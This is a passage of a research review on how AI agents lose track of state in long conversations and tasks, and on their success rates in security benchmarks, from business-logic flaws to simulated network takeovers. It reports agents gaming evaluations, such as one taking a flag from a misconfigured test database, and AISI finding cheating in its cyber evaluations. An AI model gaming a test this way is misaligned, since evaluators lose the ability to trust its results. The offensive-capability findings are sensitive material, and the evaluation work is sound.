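A model can also turn an early guess into a lasting error when a user explains a request bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later turns.

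Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The requests covered Python programming, database queries, tool calls, maths, table captions and document summaries. Fifteen models worked on them, with ten conversations for each request in each setting. As a control, the models received all the pieces at once in a list. Their scores on these lists averaged 95% of their scores on the original requests, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly.

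When the same pieces arrived over several turns, scores averaged 61% of the original. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Scores dropped even though the scoring favoured the split version, in which a model could attempt an answer after every piece and received credit for its best attempt (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of the paper).

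To separate lost ability from lost consistency, the researchers looked at the spread of scores that a model achieved on the same request:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Average aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, which means that scores dropped much more in bad conversations than in good ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71, and the 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

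These measures exaggerate how much of the loss comes from inconsistency, because four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. If a model solves such a request in nine of ten conversations when it is whole and in six of ten when it is split, its aptitude is 100 both times, and the loss appears only as unreliability. It is safer to conclude only that most models could still solve the split requests some of the time. An agent could make up for this kind of loss in a security challenge that allows many attempts, but not when handling a customer's single order.

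The conversations suggest that models often went wrong by proposing a full solution before they had all the information, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying too heavily on their earlier attempts. A further test with GPT-4o supports this account. On four of the tasks, it scored 59.1 when the request was split across messages and 76.6 when a final message restated every piece. It scored 90.9 when a new conversation began with the same pieces in a list. Since the information was the same, most of the 14-point gap between the last two scores must come from what the earlier conversation already contained.

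Length mattered less. In a test with 31 requests, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad conversations was 19 points when it received the whole request at once, 49 points when the request came in two pieces, and 71 points when it came in eight. These requests were more complex than average, which may be why splitting them into just two pieces widened the gap so much.

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. Reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes in the running-total task, where the model already had all the facts it needed. But reasoning can't supply a requirement that the user hasn't mentioned yet, so the model has to wait or ask.

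Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, therefore argue that models misread the user's intent rather than lose capability. Their remedy considerably reduced the drop across several models. Training can also reduce it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on split requests after training that included examples of withholding an answer until the information was complete. Both results are evidence against treating the 39% drop as unavoidable in long conversations.

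### Which effects have shrunk in newer models

In early 2026 Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 39% drop was measured against requests in their original wording, while the article describes the new drop as measured against lists of all the pieces. Measured against the lists, the 2025 drop was about 36%.

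Performance declines less in tool use. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests dialogues in which a user makes a request and then two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-ups. The scoring may explain part of this drop, because the judge model didn't see the tool results from earlier requests and might not have recognised information that the agent had correctly reused.

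In early 2026, frontier models still did serious damage to documents they edited repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The damage came from a few severe errors rather than a steady loss, which would have been about 1.4% per interaction. Longer interactions, larger documents and irrelevant files made it worse, and giving the models tools didn't reduce it. The document carries the state from one edit to the next, so an error stays in it even if the model no longer has a record of making it.

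The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D simulations in which each stage must trigger the next. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the model worked in the Codex CLI harness. But the longer simulations were different tasks and may have been harder in other ways, so this is weaker evidence about length than the running total provides.

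More reasoning doesn't always help either. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on decisions in long tasks where the right choice depends on how later work turns out. Accuracy was lower when the relevant work lay further ahead. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer from what it has already seen, as with the running total, but in these decisions it had much less relevant information.

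### Errors that remain in the service

A mistake in the running total exists only in the text, so correcting the history removes it completely. In the web shop, deleting the refused request for twelve units would make the agent's history look clean, but the draft order would still be gone. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be correct. Their experiment can show that a model loses track of a value even under easy conditions, and that old mistakes contribute, but not how often an agent would fail in a real shop or whether a clean history would help it there.

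Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the second point in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents mid-task and saved both the history and the exact state of the environment, then edited one or the other and let a new model continue.

Their experiments on AgentCE-Bench used tasks such as filling in a weekly plan using tools. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over at 319 saved moments when an agent had entered a wrong value. The score was the share of the next few open fields, usually including the wrong one, that held the correct value at the end. With a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the score was 66%, against 51% with an equally long note without useful content. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the plan still contained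 the wrong one. This lowered the score to 44%, from 50% with the unedited history.

The new model saw the correct value in both versions, so copying it from the history can't explain the difference. The rewritten history probably led the model to treat the field as finished. But the edits also differed in other ways, since the note came from the user's side and appeared at the end of the history. The models also had only 24 further steps and used all of them in 71% of the runs, so some runs might have failed because they ran out of steps.

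On AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the history and the true state independently. At points just after an agent had changed a database, they either kept or undid the change and set the history to show either success or failure. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
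|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The true message was better in both cases, by 17 points when the change was missing and by 11 when it was present. Six more models were then tested, and for six of the total eight, the benefit of a success message clearly depended on whether the change was actually present. These include both older models and models from 2025 and 2026, so newer models still rely heavily on their recorded history and often fail to check it against the service.

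How much this matters in practice depends on how often the record and the service disagree, which differs widely between the two benchmarks. In the AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the saved moments, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these tasks (37%), the environment contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as successfully entered. On AppWorld, all 72 changes that the agents made before the researchers intervened had taken effect as reported.

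## Solve rates on security challenges that depend on state

An agent that keeps a running total or fills in a weekly plan only has to apply known rules. In a state-dependent security challenge, it must also work out a rule the application should enforce, then create a situation where the application fails to enforce it. Published success rates for such work vary widely. The best agent succeeded in fewer than a quarter of its attempts on one benchmark from October 2026, while models from 2025 solved nine of ten challenges in another test.

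### AnonVul and its hidden checks

The low rates come from AnonVul, the benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws in *Discovery or Memorization?*. Its designers chose flaws that open-source projects had disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026, and set up each application in its vulnerable version. The agent receives the application's address, an account with limited rights and a task that the account is allowed to perform. Each system gets one attempt at every flaw with only the running application, and another with read-only access to the source code as well. Each attempt is limited to 20 minutes and $5.

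One flaw comes from a program for managing logs. Users with a reader's account may create access tokens for themselves, but the vulnerable version also lets them create tokens in an administrator's name. The program returns the same success message in both cases, so the message can't show whether an agent has exploited the flaw. AnonVul's check therefore records a success only if the program issued a real token that belongs to someone other than the user who requested it.

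Each flaw has its own check, which the agent can't see. For 59 flaws the check compares stored data before and after the attempt, for another 59 it searches the application's responses for protected content, and for the remaining 14 it detects an event such as an outgoing request. The designers confirmed that a known attack triggered each check on the vulnerable version but not on the repaired one. They also reviewed the traces of all runs and found no wrong verdicts.

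The method resembles the database comparison in *τ-bench*, but it checks for only one forbidden effect, so an agent that finds a different, real flaw gets no credit. The results therefore show how often agents find a particular flaw and understate how often they find any flaw.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 61 successes in 264 attempts.

| System | Without source code | With source code | Overall |
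|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Every system did better with the source code, by anywhere from about 2 points for Kimi K2.6 to almost 14 for GPT-5.4. The order in the middle of the table means little, because Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2 are only three successes apart.

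Together, the six systems made 12 attempts at each of the 132 flaws and solved 63 of them at least once. They solved 22 flaws only with the source code and five only without it. An agent with the code has everything that an agent without it has, so those five probably reflect variation between runs.

Workflow flaws seem harder to find than gaps in access control. The pooled success rate was 11.9 points lower for workflow and callback flaws than for all other flaws, and 11.7 points higher for access-control flaws. These comparisons don't control for other features, such as the type of application, so something other than the order of steps may make workflow flaws hard to find.

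### Why the agents failed

The researchers assigned each of the 1,353 failed attempts to one of five classes. In the largest class, which accounts for 34.6% of failures, the agent never worked out the rule, meaning who should not be able to do what, to which object and in what state.

In the code-hosting platform Gitea, a collaborator with read-only access could obtain a software release before its owner published it. Demonstrating the flaw takes a single request and no preparation. Eight of the 12 attempts still failed, because the agents didn't realise that the release was off limits to this user. GPT-5.4 reported four other genuine defects in one of these runs. A business-logic flaw can therefore be hard to find even when the agent has almost no session state to track. AnonVul mixes the difficulty of recognising such flaws with that of tracking state, while Wan's VAST separates them.

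Session state matters most in the second-largest class of failures (24.2%), in which the agent couldn't carry out or sustain a test. In one run, GLM 5.2 was testing whether a user could delete another user's passkey. It first deleted the passkey from the owner's account, which left nothing for the second user to delete. In another run, it deleted a workspace it needed for a later test. In a shop application, it made 106 tool calls with invented order numbers and never placed an order whose protection it could have tested.

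The same class also includes agents that repeated themselves or searched at random, so lost session state was probably the main cause of fewer than a quarter of all failures. In another 22.3% of failures, the agent pursued the wrong target or misunderstood the interface, and in 14.4% it misjudged its results. For example, MiniMax M2.5 treated a page as proof of access because the server returned a success code, although the page contained a message that access was unauthorised.

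The last 4.5% of failures came from agents that had seen the decisive evidence but didn't use it. Similarly, no system solved an identity-management application in which agents repeatedly found a disabled account and, separately, the flawed function. In 12 attempts, none of them tried the function on that account.

The systems failed in different ways. Opus 4.8 failed to carry out a test in 7% of its attempts and failed to infer the rule in 45%. For Kimi K2.6, the figures were 53% and 27%. Kimi's lower rate of inference failures doesn't show that it is better at inferring rules, because an agent that repeats itself from the start may never reach the point where a missing rule would stop it. Half of GPT-5.4's failures, by contrast, came from pursuing the wrong target.

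### A larger budget and the blocked runs

The researchers tested whether the limits of 20 minutes and $5 were too tight by allowing 60 minutes and $50 per run on ten flaws that no system had solved. They also added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 160 planned runs, eight succeeded, on three of the ten flaws. Four of the successes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, three from Opus 4.8 and one from GPT-5.4.

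Five of the eight successful runs stayed within the original limits, so the larger budget can explain at most three. The other five came from a newer model or from another attempt. Some agents spent the extra time continuing the same kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol spent a full hour and $27.62 on one application, testing ideas about password resets and sessions that were unrelated to the flaw. But 12 earlier attempts had already failed on each of these ten flaws, so extra time might help more with flaws of ordinary difficulty.

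OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 runs of GPT-6 Astra and one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers list these runs separately and give Astra no rank. Counting them as failures would have mistaken a safeguard block for a lack of ability. AnonVul therefore provides no evidence about Astra's ability to find business-logic flaws.

### Recognising the software

All the flaws in AnonVul were public before the tests, so a model's training data may have described them. The designers tried to prevent agents from recognising the applications by changing product names, version numbers, addresses of functions and combinations of technical details that could identify a product. They left roles, permissions and workflows unchanged, and confirmed that the known attack still worked afterwards.

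They then restored the names and versions for 20 flaws and ran all six systems again. Successes rose from 51 to 98 of 240 attempts (21.25% to 40.83%). On the file-sharing program Copyparty, successes rose from two of 12 attempts to all 12.

Memorised flaws explain only part of this increase. In 31.3% of the runs with restored names, the agent mentioned prior knowledge of the software, and in 24.2% this included knowledge about vulnerabilities. In other runs, agents knew how the product's interface worked, which a human tester could look up in the manual. For example, one successful agent on Copyparty recalled a search function specific to that product. The experiment can't separate the two kinds of knowledge, and a model may also use what it knows without mentioning it.

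Knowing a product's name can also mislead an agent. Once Kimi K2.6 knew it was dealing with Gitea, it spent its run on unrelated flaws it remembered from that product. Of the 240 pairs of attempts, 64 changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure. Chance probably accounts for some of the 17. When the researchers repeated ten successful runs without changing anything, five failed. They had deliberately included those five in the sample, so half is not an estimate of how often successful runs fail when repeated.

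With the names restored, only 4.9% of the 142 remaining failures came from an agent that hadn't inferred the rule, while 47.9% came from one that couldn't carry out or sustain a test. An agent that knows the product may already know much of what it would otherwise have to discover, which would make handling identities, objects and session state the main obstacle. The 47.9% is probably too high, because where records were incomplete, the researchers placed runs that ended without a relevant finding in this class by default.

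### A test in which agents solved nine of ten challenges

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports a much more favourable result. The two firms built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident and a flag to retrieve. An experienced human tester first solved all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in Irregular's harness, then all solved the same nine.

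At least two of the nine depended on sessions. One was an authentication bypass in which the agent had to get a session token from one part of the site and use it in another. Gemini did this in 23 steps. Another involved a flaw in the session logic of a site for router resellers. It was one of three challenges that agents solved in only 30 to 60% of runs, at about $2 per run.

Wiz Research and Irregular still count these three as solved, because an attacker can try again. The chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds (pass@4) is 76% at the lower success rate and 97% at the higher one.

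Agents did worse when they had to find the target themselves. The firms gave them only the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to look for flaws anywhere on it. The agents no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved between sites without following up promising leads. Traces from other tests show the same problem with choosing among targets.

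Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. Wiz sells software that protects companies against attacks, and Irregular's business is testing what AI models can do in security. They designed the challenges and ran the agents themselves. Evidence of capable attackers helps sell protection, and their conclusion that agents work best under professional direction benefits companies that employ such professionals. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the firms do report failures. For example, no agent solved the challenge that required looking for leaked credentials in public code repositories outside the target, and none searched there.

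An agent can also get a flag without solving the challenge. One agent gave up on the website and took the flag from a test-system database that a configuration error had left open. The firms fixed the error. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Evaluators who count flags therefore also need to read the traces, or check the effect of the attack as AnonVul does.

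### Why the two results differ

The gap probably exists because the flaws in the ten challenges were easier to recognise than those in AnonVul. Progress in AI can't explain it, because the older models had the higher success rate. Half of the ten challenges involved something the owner had left exposed, such as an open database or directory. Nearly every website should keep such things private, so an agent can identify the problem without learning the site's own rules. In AnonVul, whether an action is a violation depends on the application.

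The flag also gave the agents a clear goal. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without one, agents reported more false findings, exaggerated minor ones and had trouble telling meaningful access from noise. AnonVul's agents had to decide what counted as a violation, and the failures from misjudged results show how often they got this wrong.

Repeated attempts explain another part of the gap. AnonVul's 23.11% is a single-run success rate, while the nine solved challenges include some that agents often failed. Counting a flaw as solved if any of the 12 attempts succeeded would raise AnonVul's result to 48%, still far below nine in ten.

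The role of identity cues is less clear. The ten websites were new, so no agent could remember a published flaw in them, but they ran on ordinary software that agents could recognise. In one challenge, an agent identified a common web framework from the format of an error message, knew which misconfiguration to check and had the flag after six steps. AnonVul altered clues of this kind, and restoring them almost doubled the success rate on its 20 cases.

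The nine-in-ten figure is also very uncertain as a general success rate. If the ten challenges were a random sample from a larger set, these agents might be able to solve anywhere from about 55% to almost 100% of that set. The study includes only one challenge on session logic, and agents failed it in at least 40% of runs.

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real incident that shows how much the starting point matters. They gave an agent three directories on a compromised server, and it made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the way in. A human investigator then searched more widely and found an exposed service in about five minutes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and knew which approach to abandon.

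### AISI's simulated networks

Attacks on a whole network depend on session state differently, because the agent needs passwords and control of machines gained early to reach other machines later. It therefore has to remember which passwords and machines it has and where it can use them.

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test this. It has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the agent starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

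In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the other seven runs must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the chain.

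If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to complete 30% of its runs. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test single skills. Many steps in the network are easier than an expert-level task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how a model can be strong at individual tasks and still fail most runs of a long chain.

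OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview soon afterwards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it completed two of ten runs, averaging around 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten runs.

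With ten runs each, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version of Mythos Preview had never finished that network.

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stopped making progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

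The number of completed steps doesn't explain such a stall. AISI notes that the model may lack the security skill that the next step requires, or may be unable to sustain a plan over so long a run. The cause affects how much repeated runs with a cheaper model can achieve. A run with 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs help if the failures vary, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step each time because it lacks the skill.

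Irregular later tested newer models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate on network attack simulations, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These simulations are individual tasks, which Irregular calls "atomic" challenges, so the result doesn't show how reliably Astra would complete a 32-step chain. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes them easier than well-protected real networks. An agent that makes a mistake can therefore usually retry the step, unlike in the fictional web shop.

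### How the token budget changes the results

Runs on AISI's networks can use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expects that it would get further with a larger budget. The published averages therefore measure a model's performance at a given budget, and its maximum ability may be higher.

AISI reports that earlier models soon stopped improving when given more tokens, because they had trouble keeping track of state, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. Since November 2025, recent models have made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. That fits the view that models have become better at handling long sessions, but more tokens also allow more attempts at a difficult step. An agent that forgot half of what it had done could still benefit if the network let it retry that step.

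AISI's shorter tasks show the effect of the budget more directly. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each of these tasks to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the network budget. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Within the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth in every attempt. An evaluator who tested only with the limit might have concluded that GPT-5.5 could not solve that task.

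AISI later ran models with large budgets on tasks from other fields, including software engineering and mathematics, and argues that compute limits can hide substantial gains there as well. The estimated speed of progress also depends on the budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. But newer models scored worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks.

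AnonVul seems to contradict these findings, since ten times the money and three times the time uncovered very few additional flaws. One reason may be that in a network attack, each new password or machine shows the agent that it is making progress. An agent that hasn't understood which rule an application should enforce gets no such signal, so more time only gives it more chances to test the wrong idea. The comparison is loose, though, because AnonVul's extra runs used other models and covered only flaws that every system had already missed.

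### AgentCyberRange and networks with decoys

AISI counted steps in a single chain. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight networks with 156 internal machines in total. Of these, 43 belong to an attack chain and 113 are decoys, which are irrelevant to the attack. Some networks have honeypots (traps for intruders), antivirus software or a simulated defender. Some machines restart during the run, so an agent loses its access unless it has prepared a way back in.

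The agent receives only the address of the entry point and has 500 steps and two hours to take over as many machines as it can. Code confirms takeovers by checking for markers that the agent can place only on machines it controls. A separate part of the benchmark covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, with a limit of 150 steps. The table shows the average success rate of a single run and the share of targets an agent reached in at least one of three runs.

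| Model | Web, one run | Web, any of three | Networks, one run | Networks, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network percentages match 41 scored targets, so GPT-5.5 reached about 13 in an average run and 18 across three runs combined. On the web applications it found 31 flaws, but only 17 of them in more than one run. Agents evidently take different paths each time, so a single run shows only part of what they can find.

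Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue 12 network runs for safety reasons, and its published rate excludes them. If it refused more often on some networks than on others, the remaining runs may be easier or harder than the full set.

In the web applications, flaws were harder to find the more interactions an agent needed to reach them. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page and 11% of those six away. If each further interaction reduced the success rate by the same proportion, that proportion would be about a quarter. Some pages appear only after the user has logged in or placed an order, so reaching them requires the right session state.

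That is far more than an agent would lose through errors in carrying out known steps. Most of the loss probably comes from agents that never find the right path. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. When agents were given the addresses of the vulnerable pages, success rates rose by up to 21.8 points. Without the addresses, many agents had failed before reaching the flaw.

On the networks, by contrast, a hint that mapped the machines helped several agents only a little, because they still had to work out which machine to attack and how to get from one to the next. When the hints also covered specific weaknesses or where to find leaked credentials, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, still less than half.

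In one network, the agent had to take control of a company wiki, search it for login details, use these to enter a code repository, and then find a flaw in another application. Agents took control of the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never learned that they could reach the repository. No agent in the main comparison completed all the steps. PentestGPT-V2, which was designed specifically for security testing, also failed.

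GPT-5.5 did better in another network, where it carried credentials and access from one segment to the next and got through three segments. It didn't reach the last machine in the chain because it hadn't obtained that machine's login details from the previous one.

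## Security experiments that vary the state an agent must handle

An agent that fails a security challenge may never have recognised the flaw, or it may have recognised it but lost track of the session. The solve rate doesn't show which happened. VAST, the benchmark Wan published in November 2026, keeps the flaw fixed and changes what the agent must do before reaching it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole task fixed and changes one message the agent receives along the way.

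### One flaw behind a growing workflow

In one VAST scenario, a program is supposed to let only administrators change certain sensitive settings, but its list of protected settings contains the wrong names, so anyone allowed to edit ordinary settings can change the sensitive ones too. Wan took this flaw from a public security advisory. In the bare version, an agent that notices the wrong names can exploit the flaw with a single request.

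Wan's software then adds the conditions described earlier, one at a time: a session gate that checks for a particular header, a business record, a draft, and a lockout after errors. The business record must offset the record the agent wants to reach, as a purchase offsets a sale. It must have the same category as that record, the opposite direction, and a capacity within a set range. The draft starts with two of the agent's own records. The agent may amend it once and must then finalise it to get a reference that the flawed function requires.

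To check that the conditions work, Wan started every version of 42 scenarios and sent requests that left out a required step. The servers rejected all 210 of these requests, while a scripted solution that included the step succeeded.

The agent receives the service's address and an ordinary user account. It has one tool for sending web requests and another for computing a cryptographic code. After login, a catalogue lists the service's addresses, parameter names and object numbers. Code on the server checks whether the attack worked.

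### Where success falls

Wan first ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine flaws, each in a bare version and with the full workflow. The model solved seven of the bare versions and none of the full-workflow versions. If the workflow made no difference, each of the seven changed results would have been equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of all seven favoring the same one would be 2/2^7, or about 1.6%. The workflow very probably made these flaws harder to exploit, but nine flaws are too few to estimate the size of the effect in general.

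Each result also comes from a single run. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compares security benchmark runs that differ only in a random number that the Python interpreter uses internally and that has nothing to do with the task. If such details change the outcomes, the differences can be mistaken for a real effect. Such details are unlikely to explain a fall from seven flaws to zero, but they could explain a difference of one or two.

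DeepSeek had only 40 turns and 120 requests per run, so Wan gave Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3 up to 500 turns and unlimited requests on the nine flaws with the full workflow. Each model solved one flaw, Grok after 138 turns and GLM after 153. In the 16 failed runs, the models stopped on their own before the 500-turn limit, after an average of 360 requests.

More time was evidently not enough for these two models, though DeepSeek might have used it better. Wan also didn't test Grok and GLM on the bare versions of all nine flaws, so the flaws themselves may have caused some of the failures.

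One failed run ended when Grok refused to continue for safety reasons. In 13 of the other 15 failed runs, the server had returned an error about a voided or unfinished draft, or about a used-up quota or amendment. These agents reached the workflow and had trouble there, but it isn't clear from the error messages why they couldn't recover.

Wan ran DeepSeek and GLM on every version of four flaws to find where success falls. The table shows how many of the four each model solved.

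| Version | Nominal steps | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare flaw | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| With session gate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| With business record | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With draft | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| With lockout | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Success dropped sharply once the agents needed a business record, even in tasks without the draft or the lockout. The number of steps can't explain this drop. Together, the models solved seven of the eight two-step tasks with the session gate, which implies about 94% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, they should have solved about 82% of the three-step tasks and 67% of the six-step tasks, but they solved one of eight three-step tasks and none of the six-step tasks.

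The business record version is hard partly because an agent that tries several combinations to learn the rule can keep itself from getting the reference it needs. A mismatched record in the agent's account prevents the service from releasing that reference, even if the agent later creates a correct record.

This comparison is also small. Each model went from success to failure on three flaws, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time under the same calculation as before. Of the 33 failed runs, 32 used all of their 35 or 40 turns, so some might have succeeded with more turns.

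### The same tasks with the procedure spelled out

If agents fail because they can't work out the workflow, explaining it should help. Wan tested this on ten flaws, each in three versions (with the business record, the draft and the lockout). Three models attempted each of these 30 tasks once under each of three prompts, for 270 runs. Each run was limited to 40 turns, with no limit on requests.

With the first prompt, agents had only the service's own description in the catalogue. With a general hint, they learned which part of the catalogue to read and that they might need a header, a relationship between record fields, or a draft, but the hint named no fields and gave no order of steps. The full guide listed the steps of the draft procedure and included instructions for constructing a matching record and responding to each type of error.

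| Prompt | GLM-5.3 | Grok 4.7 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's own description | 5/30 | 5/30 | 2/30 | 12/90 |
| General hint | 6/30 | 5/30 | 3/30 | 14/90 |
| Full guide | 28/30 | 23/30 | 25/30 | 76/90 |

The three versions of a flaw have much in common, so Wan also compared the prompts flaw by flaw. GLM did better with the guide than with the description alone on all ten flaws. Grok and DeepSeek each did better with the guide on nine flaws and equally badly with both prompts on the tenth. For each model, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

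The general hint made little difference overall. Successes with the business record rose from 5 to 12 of 30, but successes on the two harder versions fell from 7 to 2 of 60. Agents may have concentrated on the first condition they understood, or the shift may be due to chance.

With the full guide, agents solved 26 of 30 tasks with the business record, 25 with the draft and 25 with the lockout. Doubling the nominal number of steps therefore barely reduced their success once they knew what the steps were. They usually carried the required record numbers, draft number and reference correctly from one request to the next. But the guide stayed in their prompt throughout, so they never had to remember the rules. The runs were also short, averaging 17 turns.

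Agents could already find the relevant field names in the catalogue. The guide added how the fields relate, the order in which to act and how to recover from errors. Because it added all of these together, the experiment can't show whether agents had failed to learn the rules or had learned them but failed to turn them into a plan. A fourth prompt that stated the rules without the sequence could have separated these explanations.

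More detail in the catalogue may help. Before the 270 runs, Wan added explicit field names to it. GLM had solved none of 12 tasks before the change and solved four of the same 12 after it, though Wan didn't design this as a controlled comparison.

Of the 14 failures with the full guide, seven were runs that Grok ended without sending a request, and the other seven occurred on two scenarios that each combine two weaknesses. Grok also sent no request in 13 of 30 runs under each of the other prompts. Among the runs in which it did send a request, Grok succeeded in 5 of 17 with the description, 5 of 17 with the hint, and all 23 with the guide. The guide therefore helped in runs where Grok sent a request, but Grok's score also counts as failures the runs in which it sent none.

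### Other workflows and VAST's limits

All ten flaws in the prompt comparison use the same server code and draft procedure. The results therefore show how three models handled one invented workflow placed in front of each flaw, and a different workflow might be much easier or harder to work out.

Wan also tested the models on six services that don't share this code. Two have their own business workflows, and four are small networks or Linux systems. Without a guide, the models succeeded in 88 of 126 runs (69.8%). In matched tasks, the extra conditions barely reduced success, from 38 of 54 to 36 of 54.

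The difference probably comes from how much information the services provide. Both business workflows publish a list of available routes, and their error messages identify the missing header or ticket. Across all six services, agents received an error in 98 runs and still completed 61 of those runs. The comparison with the shared workflow is only approximate, because the flaws and the harness also differed.

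On one of the six services, a single missing fact determined the result. The service passes jobs to worker modules, and the agent needed a module whose name the service didn't list. In all 18 runs, agents logged in, submitted jobs and collected results, but none found the name, although they tried 67 different guesses. When Wan repeated the runs with the installed modules listed, all 18 succeeded within six turns. The missing name accounts for 18 of the 38 failures on the six services.

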